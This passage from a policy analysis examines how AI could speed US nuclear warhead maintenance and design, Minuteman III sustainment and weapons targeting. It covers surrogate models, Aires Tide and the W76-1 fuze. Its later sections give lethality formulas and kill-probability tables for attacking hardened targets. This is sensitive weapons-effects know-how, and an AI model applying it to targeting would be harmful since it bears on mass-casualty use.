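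Ahrens and colleagues compare defect screening to AI-assisted medical imaging. Engineers train a model on images of parts that experts have labelled sound or faulty, and the model estimates whether a new image shows a defect. Faulty weapon parts are rare, so engineers may instead train the model on images of sound parts and have it flag anything unusual. When technicians find a serious defect, a language model trained on classified weapons documents could help them look for its cause.

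The best public example concerns new parts. Engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) have built a system that photographs a 3D-printed part layer by layer and measures the width of the printed filaments. LLNL reports that they demonstrated it on a component too large for a conventional CT scanner. The system can photograph each layer before the next one covers it, which is impossible with a finished part from the 1980s. To inspect old parts, engineers would need other images, such as X-rays, and enough examples of normal ageing to distinguish it from damage.

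False alarms can use up much of the time that AI saves. The chief executive of the Kansas City plant told the same forum that it delivered 277,000 components in one year. If software wrongly flagged one per cent of them, inspectors would have to recheck about 2,800 good parts. Making the software less sensitive would reduce that number, but more real defects would be missed. Ahrens and colleagues point out that the weapons complex often needs small quantities of unique parts, and that the failure of any one of them can be catastrophic. NNSA therefore has good reason to tolerate many false alarms.

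The Kansas City plant was built for at most two production lines at a time and now supports eight modernisation programmes. Faster inspection would help it refurbish old warheads and build new ones.

### Surrogate models and digital twins

After inspecting the parts, engineers simulate how the warhead would behave. The simulation divides the warhead into many small cells and calculates how each one changes over many small steps in time. A detailed three-dimensional simulation can take a supercomputer a long time. Engineers need many runs to learn how much the result depends on inputs they are unsure of, such as the exact strength of an old material.

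A surrogate model imitates the simulation. Engineers run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train a model to predict the results from the inputs. The trained model then predicts results for new inputs without solving the equations again. Ahrens and colleagues report surrogates up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy". At that speed, a ten-hour calculation would take 36 seconds.

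Training also takes time. Ahrens and colleagues say that complex models typically need tens of thousands to millions of examples. If engineers needed 10,000 full simulations to train a surrogate, it would save computing time only after they had used it in place of slightly more than 10,000 further simulations. Designers comparing thousands of possible shapes can easily need that many, as can engineers testing how an existing warhead responds to different combinations of uncertain inputs.

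Researchers can train a model with less data by building known physics into it, for example by penalising predictions that violate conservation of energy. Livermore's Vidya project has brought together work on such models and on learning from sparse data since 2019, according to LLNL. The approach suits weapons work because the laboratories have data from few full-scale experiments and a limited number of past nuclear tests.

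A surrogate might predict how a type of component responds to heat, while the digital twin of a single component would also include its measured dimensions, material batch and inspection results. Engineers could use the twin to assess whether a small flaw matters in that part. MacInnes reports that Budil hopes digital twins and AI-assisted analysis will help decide whether to accept a newly made part or replace it.

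The Department of Energy's *AI*, a short public summary, also mentions digital twins of existing weapons that would predict ageing. These are harder to make because engineers can't measure a 40-year-old part as it was when it left the factory, whereas sensors can record a new part throughout its manufacture. Engineers can measure the old part now, and a refurbished warhead can have full digital records for its replacement parts, but a new warhead could have such records from the start.

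Better ageing models would be useful even if pits last a century. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at the Hudson Institute*, Hruby warned that other ageing problems also needed continual assessment. She said NNSA had not maintained many of the necessary tools well while it gave priority to production facilities. She wanted predictions of ageing to improve as much as new computing and experiments had improved design.

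### Margins and uncertainties

Engineers summarize inspection and simulation results as the ratio of the performance margin to their uncertainty about it, as they do for ageing pits.

Suppose a component has a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4. (These figures are again invented and do not describe a real weapon.) The ratio is 10/4, or 2.5. Now suppose that engineers replace the full simulation with a surrogate, whose predictions differ from the simulation's by about 3 units. If this error is independent of the existing uncertainty, they combine the two by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

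√(4² + 3²) = √25 = 5

The ratio falls to 10/5, or 2.0. The component is as good as before, but the engineers know less about it because they used a faster and less accurate method.

This ratio depends on the two errors being independent. If both tended to make the component look better than it is, engineers might have to add them directly, which would raise the uncertainty to 7 and lower the ratio to about 1.4. This could happen if the surrogate was least accurate in the same conditions as the simulation it learned from.

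A surrogate can also raise the ratio. Suppose much of the original uncertainty arose because engineers could run only a few simulations. If thousands of surrogate runs let them reduce it from 4 to 3, and the surrogate's own error was 1, the total uncertainty would be about 3.2 and the ratio would rise to about 3.2 as well. But the extra runs might instead reveal a combination of inputs that nobody had considered, and show that the uncertainty is larger than 4. This would still be useful to know, although it would weaken the case for keeping the warhead.

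Engineers can avoid much of the surrogate's error by using it only to search. They might use it to screen 100,000 combinations, then run the full simulation on the 50 that look most dangerous. The final assessment would then rest on the full simulation, though the search could miss the worst case. Ahrens and colleagues are similarly cautious and would restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions, or keep a person involved, until researchers solve the problems of trust in AI.

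### Why old data suit old warheads better

Machine-learning models are usually most reliable for cases similar to their training data, where known examples on all sides limit how wrong a prediction can be. Outside that range, models that fit the known data equally well may give different predictions.

Formulas that fit the same ageing data can predict very different lifetimes. Suppose a part starts with a margin of 10 units and engineers have measurements up to age 40. Under one formula, the margin shrinks by 0.1 units a year. Under another, the total loss is 0.0025 times the square of the part's age in years. Both give a loss of 4 units at age 40 and never differ by more than 1 unit before then, so engineers can't tell which is right if the measurements scatter by a unit or two. But the margin runs out at age 100 under the first formula and at about 63 under the second. To settle the question,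 engineers would need to understand the chemistry, age samples artificially or wait for older parts, because fitting the existing data more closely would not help.

One common safeguard is to train several models and check whether they agree. If their predictions diverge, engineers know they have gone beyond what the data can support. Agreement is less informative, because all the models may have learned from the same flawed simulation.

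For a warhead already in service, engineers mainly extrapolate from its current age to older ages. Technicians open a few more warheads each year and collect data at the new age, which will soon reveal any error in the forecast for next year. The design also stays close to one that the United States has tested in a nuclear explosion, so the old test data describe nearly the same object. Those data become less applicable if refurbishment adds new materials or uses parts made by new methods. A decision to keep a warhead for 30 more years also requires a much longer forecast than the yearly assessment does.

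A new design can differ from past weapons in shape, materials and manufacture at once. There are no old examples to inspect, and current policy rules out an explosive test. Simulations can fill gaps in the training data, as Ahrens and colleagues propose, but if the simulation is wrong for the unfamiliar design, a surrogate model trained on it will reproduce the error. Designers can reduce this risk by staying close to familiar designs. The W87-1, for example, is based on nuclear components that the United States has already tested. AI is therefore most reliable for warheads that resemble earlier ones, though NNSA's leaders are most eager to use it to reach unfamiliar designs quickly.

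Budil shares some of this caution. When asked whether powerful models might make future designers overconfident, she called "technical humility" one of the laboratories' most important competencies and added that physical reality can always prove a prediction wrong.

### Faster computers and faster models

The Los Alamos Study Group reported that both design laboratories had sped up their design calculations twentyfold. At Livermore, the gain comes mostly from a new computer rather than AI. In SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, who runs the laboratory's weapons programme, says that El Capitan, its newest supercomputer, is about 20 times faster than its predecessor. He also says that AI was not the reason for buying the machine and that his team was "just jumping into" AI. All three weapons laboratories share El Capitan,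 so it may account for some of the gain at Los Alamos too.

A faster computer can solve the same equations sooner without changing the answer, whereas a surrogate saves time by approximating it. A twentyfold speedup from El Capitan therefore need not reduce accuracy, but engineers should ask how much accuracy they lose for a thousandfold speedup from a surrogate. Faster computers can also generate a surrogate's training examples sooner. The effects of faster computers and surrogates will become harder to separate as the laboratories buy machines suited to both simulation and AI. In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

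Faster computing can shorten a weapons programme by no more than the time spent on calculations. If calculations accounted for two years of a ten-year programme, making them 20 times faster would reduce the total to about 8.1 years. Faster computing could halve the programme only if calculations took up more than half of it. Wallin attributes today's long timelines largely to production, in which the country invested less after the Cold War because it had less need to build weapons.

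### The Genesis Mission and commercial models

Since the White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, the Department of Energy has published 26 challenges for it, seven of which concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scoles. Some of the seven cover defence against nuclear threats, such as detecting smuggled material or tracing its origin. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* also includes one on integrating design and production for nuclear deterrence, and another on streamlining production and removing red tape. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the challenges draw largely on projects the laboratories already had, so Genesis should not get all the credit for their results.

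In *NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams Remarks at SW21*, Williams (2026) told a conference on strategic weapons that all of NNSA's AI work would now go through Genesis. The agency was to spend $600 million on AI that year. In January it had hired Amazon Web Services to link the company's AI and cloud software to the weapons laboratories' supercomputers.

The laboratories use general-purpose commercial models as well as specialised surrogates. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Planned uses included studying plutonium ageing, a maintenance task. Williams writes that the commercial model later used to design Aires Tide had safeguards configured for national security work. It ran on computers cut off from outside networks, so only the US government could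 see its answers.

A language model can write code, set up simulations, read the results and suggest what to try next, but unlike a surrogate, it does not stand in for the physics simulation. Livermore researchers have built AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to install and troubleshoot large computing applications. Researchers at the three laboratories also use agents to help design fusion experiments. Jon Belof, a Livermore physicist quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, called semi-autonomous AI systems working alongside a human designer "a natural next step".

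Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Scoles, sees the use of AI in weapons work as the latest stage in a long history of computing. He describes possible uses ranging from correcting the grammar of a policy memo to letting a machine decide to launch an attack, and Scoles places Genesis's nuclear plans somewhere in between. Much of the work is probably ordinary computing, but it can still have large effects if it makes new weapons much quicker to develop.

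### Aires Tide

NNSA presented its first demonstration of Genesis in June 2026. Aires Tide, a flight test instrument and not a warhead, is a cone-shaped vehicle 11 feet long that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would be exposed to on its way to a target.

Engineers connected an AI model to their simulation software. An engineer might ask for a structure that held the instruments in a particular place without letting them overheat, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described this process in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* and said engineers would otherwise have to set up and evaluate each version by hand. El Capitan simulated heat flow and vibration, and the AI also helped decide where to place sensors and electrical components.

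The engineers then 3D-printed the body as seven nested pieces so that the printer could make them all at once, which took less than six days. They had made an early prototype from carbon fibre in January and used a heat-resistant nickel alloy for the final version.

NNSA (2026) claimed that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years. That is slightly less than five times faster. NNSA may have used a different baseline, but it gave only the ratios. By these dates, work began before the order that launched Genesis.

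The savings are large by either figure, but AI produced only part of them. Printing the pieces together saved time and money, and the project had some of the world's fastest computers. Nobody has published a comparison with a team that had the same printers and computers but no AI.

In May engineers dropped two smaller versions of Aires Tide from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one of them. Sandia National Laboratories describes one drop as a test of a half-scale vehicle. An object falling from that height moves much more slowly than a missile warhead re-entering the atmosphere, so the drops could test stability and instruments but not the full heat of re-entry. Sandia says it created Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator and not for production.

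A warhead would be much harder to develop quickly because, unlike Aires Tide, it needs nuclear materials, special factories and proof that it is safe and reliable. Turner's team had difficulty even sharing design files between sites. Cheaper flight tests could still help maintain the existing stockpile. Better data on heat and vibration would make engineers more certain whether an old component can withstand a flight.

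The table compares the reported gains. It includes the B61-13 because NNSA delivered the first one almost a year early. Williams attributed this to managers' instructions to accept more risk in the programme and to the staff's response.

| What became faster | Reported gain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing at Livermore | About 20 times | El Capitan replaced an older machine |
| A calculation by surrogate model | Up to 1,000 times | Machine learning, with some loss of accuracy |
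| Development of Aires Tide | About 5 times by Sandia's dates; 7 times according to NNSA | AI, supercomputers and 3D printing together |
| First B61-13 bomb | Almost a year early | Managers accepted more programme risk |

### Williams's case for tailored weapons

Williams sees Aires Tide as a model for developing future weapons. In his September essay, he argues that the United States needs to field weapons quickly when new threats appear, although warheads normally take many years to develop. His earlier speech gave the example of the B61-12 bomb. Refurbishment work began in 2008, but the first bomb was not ready until 2021 and the last until 2024. By then, he argued, the balance of power had changed. He wants new weapons particularly for regional conflicts, and describes them as "prompt, precise, and proportional".

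NNSA's Nuclear Deterrence Rapid Capabilities Team is meant to provide them. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities*, NNSA set up the team in 2025 to cut the time for fielding a new weapon from ten years to between three and five. The team is assessing several concepts with the Department of War and choosing designs that factories can make quickly. Williams has set it a goal of two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

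Williams denies that this is an arms race and calls it a "capabilities race" in science and manufacturing. He claims that quick production will discourage rivals from developing exotic weapons. This implies that the ability to build weapons helps deter rivals, and that the country might not need to build many of them.

The argument has some force, because a rival considering an expensive new weapon would have to take into account that the United States could respond within a few years. But rivals may see the same preparations as a reason to speed up their own work, and Williams still wants the new weapons built. He told the conference that the best way to deter adversaries was to field weapons faster than they could, and in numbers that suited the threat. A country that relied on its ability to build weapons for deterrence could more easily postpone making them.

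Critics also question the need for the weapons. The Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon*, a report that predates the essay, argues that new tactical nuclear weapons add little to deterrence and that preparing to fight and win a nuclear war makes nuclear use more likely. Williams thinks proportional weapons would make the American threat to respond more believable. Faster engineering cannot resolve this disagreement because it is about how adversaries and presidents would behave in a crisis.

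Others worry about oversight. Greg Mello, who directs the Los Alamos Study Group, expects new weapons to enter development without any public or congressional debate, and says that NNSA is loosening safety and security rules to move faster. Congress has since received a budget request that mentions future programmes, so his prediction of no debate at all now looks too strong. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, warns that AI could speed up weapons work without improving the public's ability to question it. It also fears that software could misstate a safety requirement or rely on outdated records, leaving workers without the right protection. The group wants clear rules on when staff may use AI, independent checks of the results and somebody accountable when a recommendation is wrong.

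Williams blames long schedules on a "stewardship mindset" and says the B61-13 was early because of greater tolerance of risk. According to Mello, officials at the January conference named the workforce as the greatest remaining barrier. If culture, factories and staff are the main constraints, AI may contribute less to the three-to-five-year goal than the publicity around Aires Tide implies. The pressure to meet that goal could also leave less time for the experiments that an unfamiliar design needs most.

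### Substitute, complement or accelerator

NNSA currently plans to use AI mainly to speed up its work. The Department of Energy writes that AI may "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". So far, public evidence shows faster calculations and a quickly built test vehicle, but no one has shown that AI brought a nuclear warhead into service earlier.

AI used in routine maintenance complements NNSA's other warhead work. NNSA would keep inspecting and assessing old warheads, and would continue the W87-1 and W93 programs, whether or not it used AI.

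AI could substitute for a new warhead where uncertainty about ageing is the main reason for a replacement. Engineers would have to show that the old warhead's margin will remain large enough for at least as long as it would take to replace it. Developing replacements faster would make this easier, because they would not have to predict as far ahead. In the earlier example, the two ageing formulas differ by about 1.7 units thirteen years beyond the data, and by only about 0.6 units at five years. A government confident that it could build a replacement in five years could wait longer before starting, and would have better data when it had to decide.

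To take advantage of this, a government would need to decide in advance what evidence would trigger production of a replacement warhead. It might keep the replacement at the design stage unless the old warhead's forecast ratio of margin to uncertainty fell below an agreed level. Such a rule would not address demands for new military effects or more warheads.

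## Keeping existing missiles in service with AI

The choice of missile partly determines the choice of warhead. NNSA is developing the W87-1 for Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement for Minuteman III. Spaulding thinks the Air Force is very unlikely to put the W87-1 on Minuteman III, even for a few years, because that would require expensive flight tests and changes to the stage that releases the warheads. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* reports that a senior NNSA official listed the W87-1 as a warhead for both missiles at a Senate hearing in April 2026, but it mentions no plan to adapt Minuteman III to carry the warhead.

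Sentinel will also enter service with existing W87-0 warheads and receive W87-1s only as NNSA makes them. If Minuteman III stays in service longer and Sentinel arrives later, there will be few missiles to carry the first W87-1s, which are due in fiscal 2033. That would weaken the case for making them on the present schedule, but only temporarily, because the Air Force still intends to replace every Minuteman.

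Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years. The Air Force now keeps 400 of the missiles in 450 silos. Each of 45 underground launch centres has a crew that controls ten silos through protected cables. Keeping the missile in service therefore also means maintaining a large network of old buildings and electronics.

### The request for an AI agent

The Air Force has a lot of data about Minuteman III but has trouble using it. In a request for information on 24 July 2026, it told companies that the programme kept key data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", ranging from shared networks to local hard drives. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* reports that, as a result, staff spend many hours on tasks such as working out when parts may need replacing. The Air Force wants an AI agent that can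 collect design drawings, maintenance data and other records and display them in a single interface in near real time. The Air Force and the contractor would negotiate how much manual work the agent must save. The notice includes no role for the agent in launching missiles.

Earlier attempts to combine the data failed, and the Air Force's only explanation was "a range of challenges". Language models may do better in one respect, because they can read free-text notes and old documents that people would once have had to convert by hand. But they could also match records wrongly. If two systems use different names for the same gyroscope, or the same name for different ones, an agent could attach one part's repair history to another.

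The first phase will cover only controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but ranks below secret. The Air Force may later add secret data. Starting with less sensitive records is prudent, but the agent might miss some of the most important problems. *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a review of the missile's future by Congress's auditors at GAO, leaves out a table of specific maintenance risks because the Pentagon considered it classified.

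Shortly before the request, the Pentagon awarded a $31 million contract to Air, a software firm formerly called Govini, to identify gaps and risks in the missile supply chain. The firm has worked on Minuteman III since 2022, and the new contract runs until June 2029, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support*. Its software should help the Air Force see which parts may go out of production in time to buy more or find another supplier. The contract also covers purchasing for Sentinel, Minuteman III's replacement, so the same software will support both missiles.

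Companies had until August to answer the request for an agent, and the Air Force had apparently announced no award by early December. Air has since won another contract, worth up to $200 million over five years, but it is for Army software (Edwards, *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*, 2026). The largest recent award for land-based missiles went to Amentum, an engineering contractor. On 30 November the Pentagon announced a $5.24 billion order for missile development support until June 2035 (Morningstar, *Amentum Services Awarded $5.24 Billion Air Force Contract*, 2026). That is about 170 times the value of Air's missile contract. The work consists of systems engineering and integration across the missile programmes (Singsit, *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract*, 2026).

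### How predictive maintenance works

In predictive maintenance, technicians replace a part when evidence suggests it will soon fail, instead of waiting until it breaks or reaches a fixed age.

Engineers first compile the age, manufacturing batch, silo history, repairs and test readings of every copy of the part. The July request is mostly about this step. Engineers then mark which copies failed and when, and train a model to recognise patterns that preceded the failures, such as a slowly rising electrical current. The model estimates the chance that a part will fail within, say, a year, based on its latest record. Engineers choose the level of risk at which technicians should check the part. The technicians record what they find, and engineers retrain the model on the results.

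The histories can mislead. If technicians replace a working part at age 20, the record shows only that it lasted at least 20 years. A model trained only on the parts that failed will underestimate how long the whole group lasts. Statistical methods can account for the survivors, but they need reliable installation and removal dates, which may be spread over several of the 60 systems. Serious failures are also rare in a fleet of 400 missiles, and many parts are reaching ages for which no records exist. Forecasts for 2050 therefore have the same problem as long forecasts of warhead ageing.

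Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of the 400 missiles, or eight, have a failing part. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. (The figures are invented.) To the nearest whole missile, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing part | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Sound part | 20 | 372 | 392 |

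Only about seven of the 27 flagged missiles have a failing part. The detector is still useful, because technicians who checked 27 missiles at random would find an average of only about 0.5 failing parts. If the fault affected two missiles instead of eight, the detector would raise about two true alarms and still 20 false ones.

A second test could remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and the two tests' errors were independent, applying it to the 27 flagged missiles would leave six or seven true alarms and about one false one. Technicians might also wrongly clear another failing part. The errors would hardly be independent if both tests relied on the same faulty records.

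Whether 20 false alarms are acceptable depends on how technicians have to check them. Reading an instrument remotely takes little time or money. Opening the silo and taking the missile off alert unnecessarily is expensive and disruptive, particularly since the Air Force has to keep its missiles ready to launch at all times.

### Spare parts, test flights and silos

Better predictions help only if the Air Force can act on them. The Minuteman III programme office has concluded that the missile could operate until 2050. Its officials told GAO that the missile was performing well and that they had enough missiles to keep the required number on alert until then. GAO did not do its own engineering study, and the public version of its review omits the details. GAO also warned that parts were in limited supply and that the Air Force would have to overhaul some subsystems.

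Officials have become much more optimistic about how long the missile can last. In 2021 the Air Force told Congress that it would reach the end of its life in 2036. The head of Strategic Command said the same year that there was "no more margin" to keep it in service, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO*, a news item on the review. The Air Force later assessed that the missiles could last until 2045, and the head of the programme then asked his staff to consider five more years, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The estimates grew as Sentinel fell behind schedule. Engineers may have studied the missiles more closely once they had to, but the Air Force also had a reason to stress the missile's age while seeking money for a replacement. Its earlier warnings and its current confidence both deserve some scepticism.

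Better data can only partly solve the problem of spare parts. Some manufacturers have stopped making them, and technicians have little freedom to use substitutes. They must use exact part numbers even for cable clamps and packing material, and approval for any change takes an average of 30 days, according to Air University's *Overcoming the Nuclear Enterprise Sustainment Crisis*, a research proposal. AI could find a similar commercial part and draft the paperwork, but engineers would still have to approve the part and a manufacturer would have to make it.

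Test flights use up whole missiles. The Air Force launches several unarmed Minutemen a year to check their reliability and accuracy. In 2020 the Secretary of Defense allowed it to run fewer tests to save parts. Programme officials now expect to need test flights until 2045, but GAO found that they had no plan for testing after 2030. GAO recommended that they make one quickly, and the Pentagon agreed.

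Suppose the Air Force had 60 missiles to spare for tests. They would last 15 years at four flights a year and 20 years at three, but fewer flights would provide less evidence. If there were no failures in five years at four flights a year, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below about 14 per cent. At three flights a year, they could be equally confident only that it was below about 18 per cent. Engineers can use AI to combine flight results with ground tests and learn more from each launch, but they still need launches to check its predictions.

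The Minuteman III's guidance system may need new hardware. On 1 May 2026 the Air Force asked companies how they could help keep it working until 2050, with separate requests covering the gyroscopes, accelerometers, star sensor, flight computer and other parts. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026) infers from the separate requests that the Air Force wants to deal with individual parts rather than replace the whole system. The notice was a request for information, not a contract, and gave companies three weeks to reply. An AI model might predict which gyroscopes will fail first, but if nobody makes that type any more, the Air Force will need a new type, and testing it in flight would use up more of the existing missiles.

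The ground equipment is less certain to last than the missiles. Officials told GAO that they did not know how well some of it would age, including basic components such as resistors and capacitors. Sensors and software could help the Air Force decide which silos to repair first, but the repairs would still take money, materials and trained people. The Air Force needs about six years to fully train a missile maintainer, and it will need more maintainers while it operates both Minuteman III and Sentinel.

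### Sentinel or a longer extension

The Air Force wants Sentinel partly because it would replace the ground network as well as the missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) presents it as a digital system that will be easier to adapt. The Air Force has also decided to build new silos, because excavating and converting 450 old ones, each somewhat different, would be hazardous and unpredictably expensive. The Pentagon expects Sentinel to have better range, accuracy and protection against cyberattack. A 2014 Air Force analysis concluded that buying a new missile would be cheaper than extending Minuteman III's service life.

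Spaulding doubts that the improvements justify the programme. In an analysis he cites, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, points out that a missile has usually released its warhead before defences can intercept it, so a better missile would do little to get the warhead through. He also asks why the Navy can extend the life of its Trident II missiles if the Air Force cannot do the same for Minuteman. The comparison is fair for the missile itself, but Minuteman, unlike Trident, also depends on 450 ageing silos and thousands of miles of buried cable.

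The 2014 cost comparison is now out of date. Sentinel's price has more than doubled, and its delays mean the Air Force will have to pay for both a long extension of Minuteman III and the new missile. It already spends over $2 billion a year operating and sustaining Minuteman, with ten investment programmes under way.

ExchangeMonitor's *USAF wants to solidify requirements for Sentinel silos, launch centers* reports a Pentagon finding that gives the Air Force a stronger argument: a remade first-stage booster for Minuteman III would enter service later than Sentinel. This is consistent with the programme office's expectation that the existing missiles will last until 2050. But if their motors aged faster than expected, better data might give the Air Force several years' warning but no quick remedy. A government that chose a long extension would be wise to start work on new boosters early.

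Sentinel's schedule is also uncertain. The Air Force originally expected it to enter service in 2029. After a large cost overrun in 2024, the Pentagon let the programme continue but withdrew its approval for full development (Milestone B) and ordered a restructuring. Officials blamed an unrealistic schedule, incomplete design work and the decline of the missile industry. In September 2025 they hoped to regain approval by mid-2027, but Defense One (2026) reported in February that they now aimed to do so by the end of 2026. They expect the first missiles to enter service in the early 2030s.

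The Air Force plans the first launch for 2027, while GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), also published in February, gives March 2028. GAO may have used the schedule from before the latest changes, but it also found that software development was slower than expected and the software design was unfinished. In September the Air Force stacked an inert Sentinel on its test pad and said that 2027 was still achievable, according to Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026) noted that new cost figures were not ready that month. On 5 December, Wolfe's *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (2026) reported that approval was close.

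For now, AI for Minuteman III complements the new missile and warhead. The Air Force needs the old missile until Sentinel is ready, and would continue with Sentinel whether or not the AI agent worked. The agent could become part of a substitute if the government used better evidence about Minuteman's condition to postpone Sentinel and the W87-1. Milestone B would not rule this out, because it permits development but not production. Congress could still require an updated comparison of Sentinel with a long Minuteman extension, including new boosters and ground equipment, before paying for Sentinel missiles in quantity.

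## Better targeting in place of new warheads

Upgrades can make an old missile more effective than it was when new. If its warhead lands closer to the target or explodes at a better height, a small explosion can destroy a target that would otherwise require a larger one. Planners can then assign the warhead to targets they had reserved for a more powerful weapon, which weakens the case for building a replacement. The United States has already done this once, by fitting a new fuze to an old submarine warhead. AI might extend the approach by steering weapons more accurately, planning attacks that use fewer of them, or finding hidden forces.

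### Why accuracy can stand in for explosive power

Engineers harden missile silos and command posts with concrete and steel, so only the intense pressure close to an explosion will destroy them. At such short distances, the pressure is roughly proportional to the yield (the energy of the explosion) divided by the cube of the distance. A weapon with eight times the yield therefore produces the same pressure twice as far away.

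Hafemeister's *Science and society test VIII*, a physics-teaching paper from the early 1980s, uses this rule to explain "lethality", a measure that featured in Senate testimony on the SALT II arms treaty. The distance within which a given target fails grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area within which an explosion will destroy it grows with the yield to the power 2/3. Against this stands the area over which the weapons scatter. The usual measure of miss distance is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle in which half the weapons land, and the scatter grows with its square. Lethality K compares the two areas:

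K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving a warhead's miss distance quadruples its lethality. A bigger explosion would need eight times the yield to achieve the same result, because lethality is proportional to yield to the power of 2/3, and 8^(2/3) is 4.

If weapons scatter randomly around a target, the target's chance of surviving one warhead falls exponentially as the warhead's lethality rises. For example, if a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, quadrupling its lethality cuts the target's chance of survival to 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, so the chance of destruction rises to about 94 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that one weapon in five fails before it arrives.

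| Change to the weapon | Lethality | Chance of destroying the target, if it arrives | Allowing for 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Yield doubled | 1.6 | 67% | 53% |
| Yield multiplied by eight | 4 | 94% | 75% |
| Miss distance halved | 4 | 94% | 75% |
| Miss distance quartered | 16 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Halving the miss distance a second time achieves much less than halving it the first time, because by then most failures come from weapons that never reach their targets. After that, a planner would gain more by spending on reliability, including maintenance tools that find failing parts, than on better guidance.

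Greater accuracy has allowed lower yields before. Hafemeister notes that the typical miss distance of American missiles fell from about five miles in 1954 to a quarter of a mile in 1970, while the United States cut the yield of its warheads by a factor of about 100. By the formula, it could have cut them by a factor of 8,000. He concludes that the United States used the rest of the improvement to attack harder targets and make success more certain. Military planners may use AI in the same way, to set harder tasks for each warhead rather than to avoid building new ones.

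The formula also overstates the attacker's chances of success. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction that US Strategic Command released under freedom of information law. The command's planners multiply the chance that a weapon arrives by the chance that it then does the intended damage. Better accuracy raises only the chance of damage, while arrival depends on the weapon working properly and getting past defences, among other things. The calculation also leaves out the chance that crews never receive a valid order.

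Some errors affect many weapons at once. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy America's missile silos. In theory, two warheads per silo would have destroyed 86 per cent of the silos if every missile worked, and 72 per cent if a quarter of the missiles failed. But if the attacker's map put a missile field 20 metres too far south, every warhead would miss in the same direction, and sending more would not average out the error. One explosion could also destroy the next warhead to arrive. Bunn and Tsipis judged that Soviet leaders could not reasonably count on destroying much more than half the silos. Shared software could add to the problem, because a fault in one guidance program would affect every weapon that used it.

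### The W76-1 fuze

The W76 is the most numerous American warhead, and its refurbished version, the W76-1, began reaching the Navy in 2009. The refurbishment included a new fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) explains that the old fuze detonated the warhead at a height fixed before launch, whereas the new one can adjust that height in flight to make up for what would have been a near miss. This makes the warhead more likely to explode close enough to destroy a hardened target, although it flies no more accurately than before.

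*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimated that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of US ballistic missiles. According to the paper, about 20 per cent of the warheads on US submarines could destroy hardened targets a decade earlier, and all of them could by 2017. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that the fuze had about doubled the submarine fleet's killing power, according to a 2021 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation.

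Part of the gap between "double" and "triple" may come from different ways of measuring the improvement. If a new fuze raises a warhead's chance of destroying its target from 50 to 87.5 per cent, one new warhead is as effective as three old ones, because three independent attempts at 50 per cent have an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success. But the chance of success per warhead has less than doubled. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for the W76-1. The same fuze would add little against an easy target, which the old warhead might already destroy nine times in ten.

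NNSA maintains that the refurbished warhead has no new military capabilities. It had a reason to say so, because the Obama administration had promised in 2010 to add neither new warheads nor new military capabilities. Physics Today found other official statements that contradict NNSA's claim. In its fiscal 2016 budget documents, the Pentagon wrote that the new fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability". In 1997 George Nanos, the admiral then in charge of the Navy's strategic missiles, wrote that a new fuze and a more accurate missile would together let the W76 threaten hardened targets.

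In Defense One's *Let's Correct a Misperception About Nuclear Modernization* (2022), Jim Cooper and Doug Lamborn, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House subcommittee on strategic forces, took NNSA's side. They wrote that the Pentagon had told them the fuzes "affect reliability far more than performance". They also found it implausible that "fine-tuning some widgets" could double a capability that would otherwise cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They had access to secret information that their critics lacked, but their argument from cost is weak. The lethality formula shows why a cheap component that brings explosions closer to the target can raise lethality as much as a large increase in yield.

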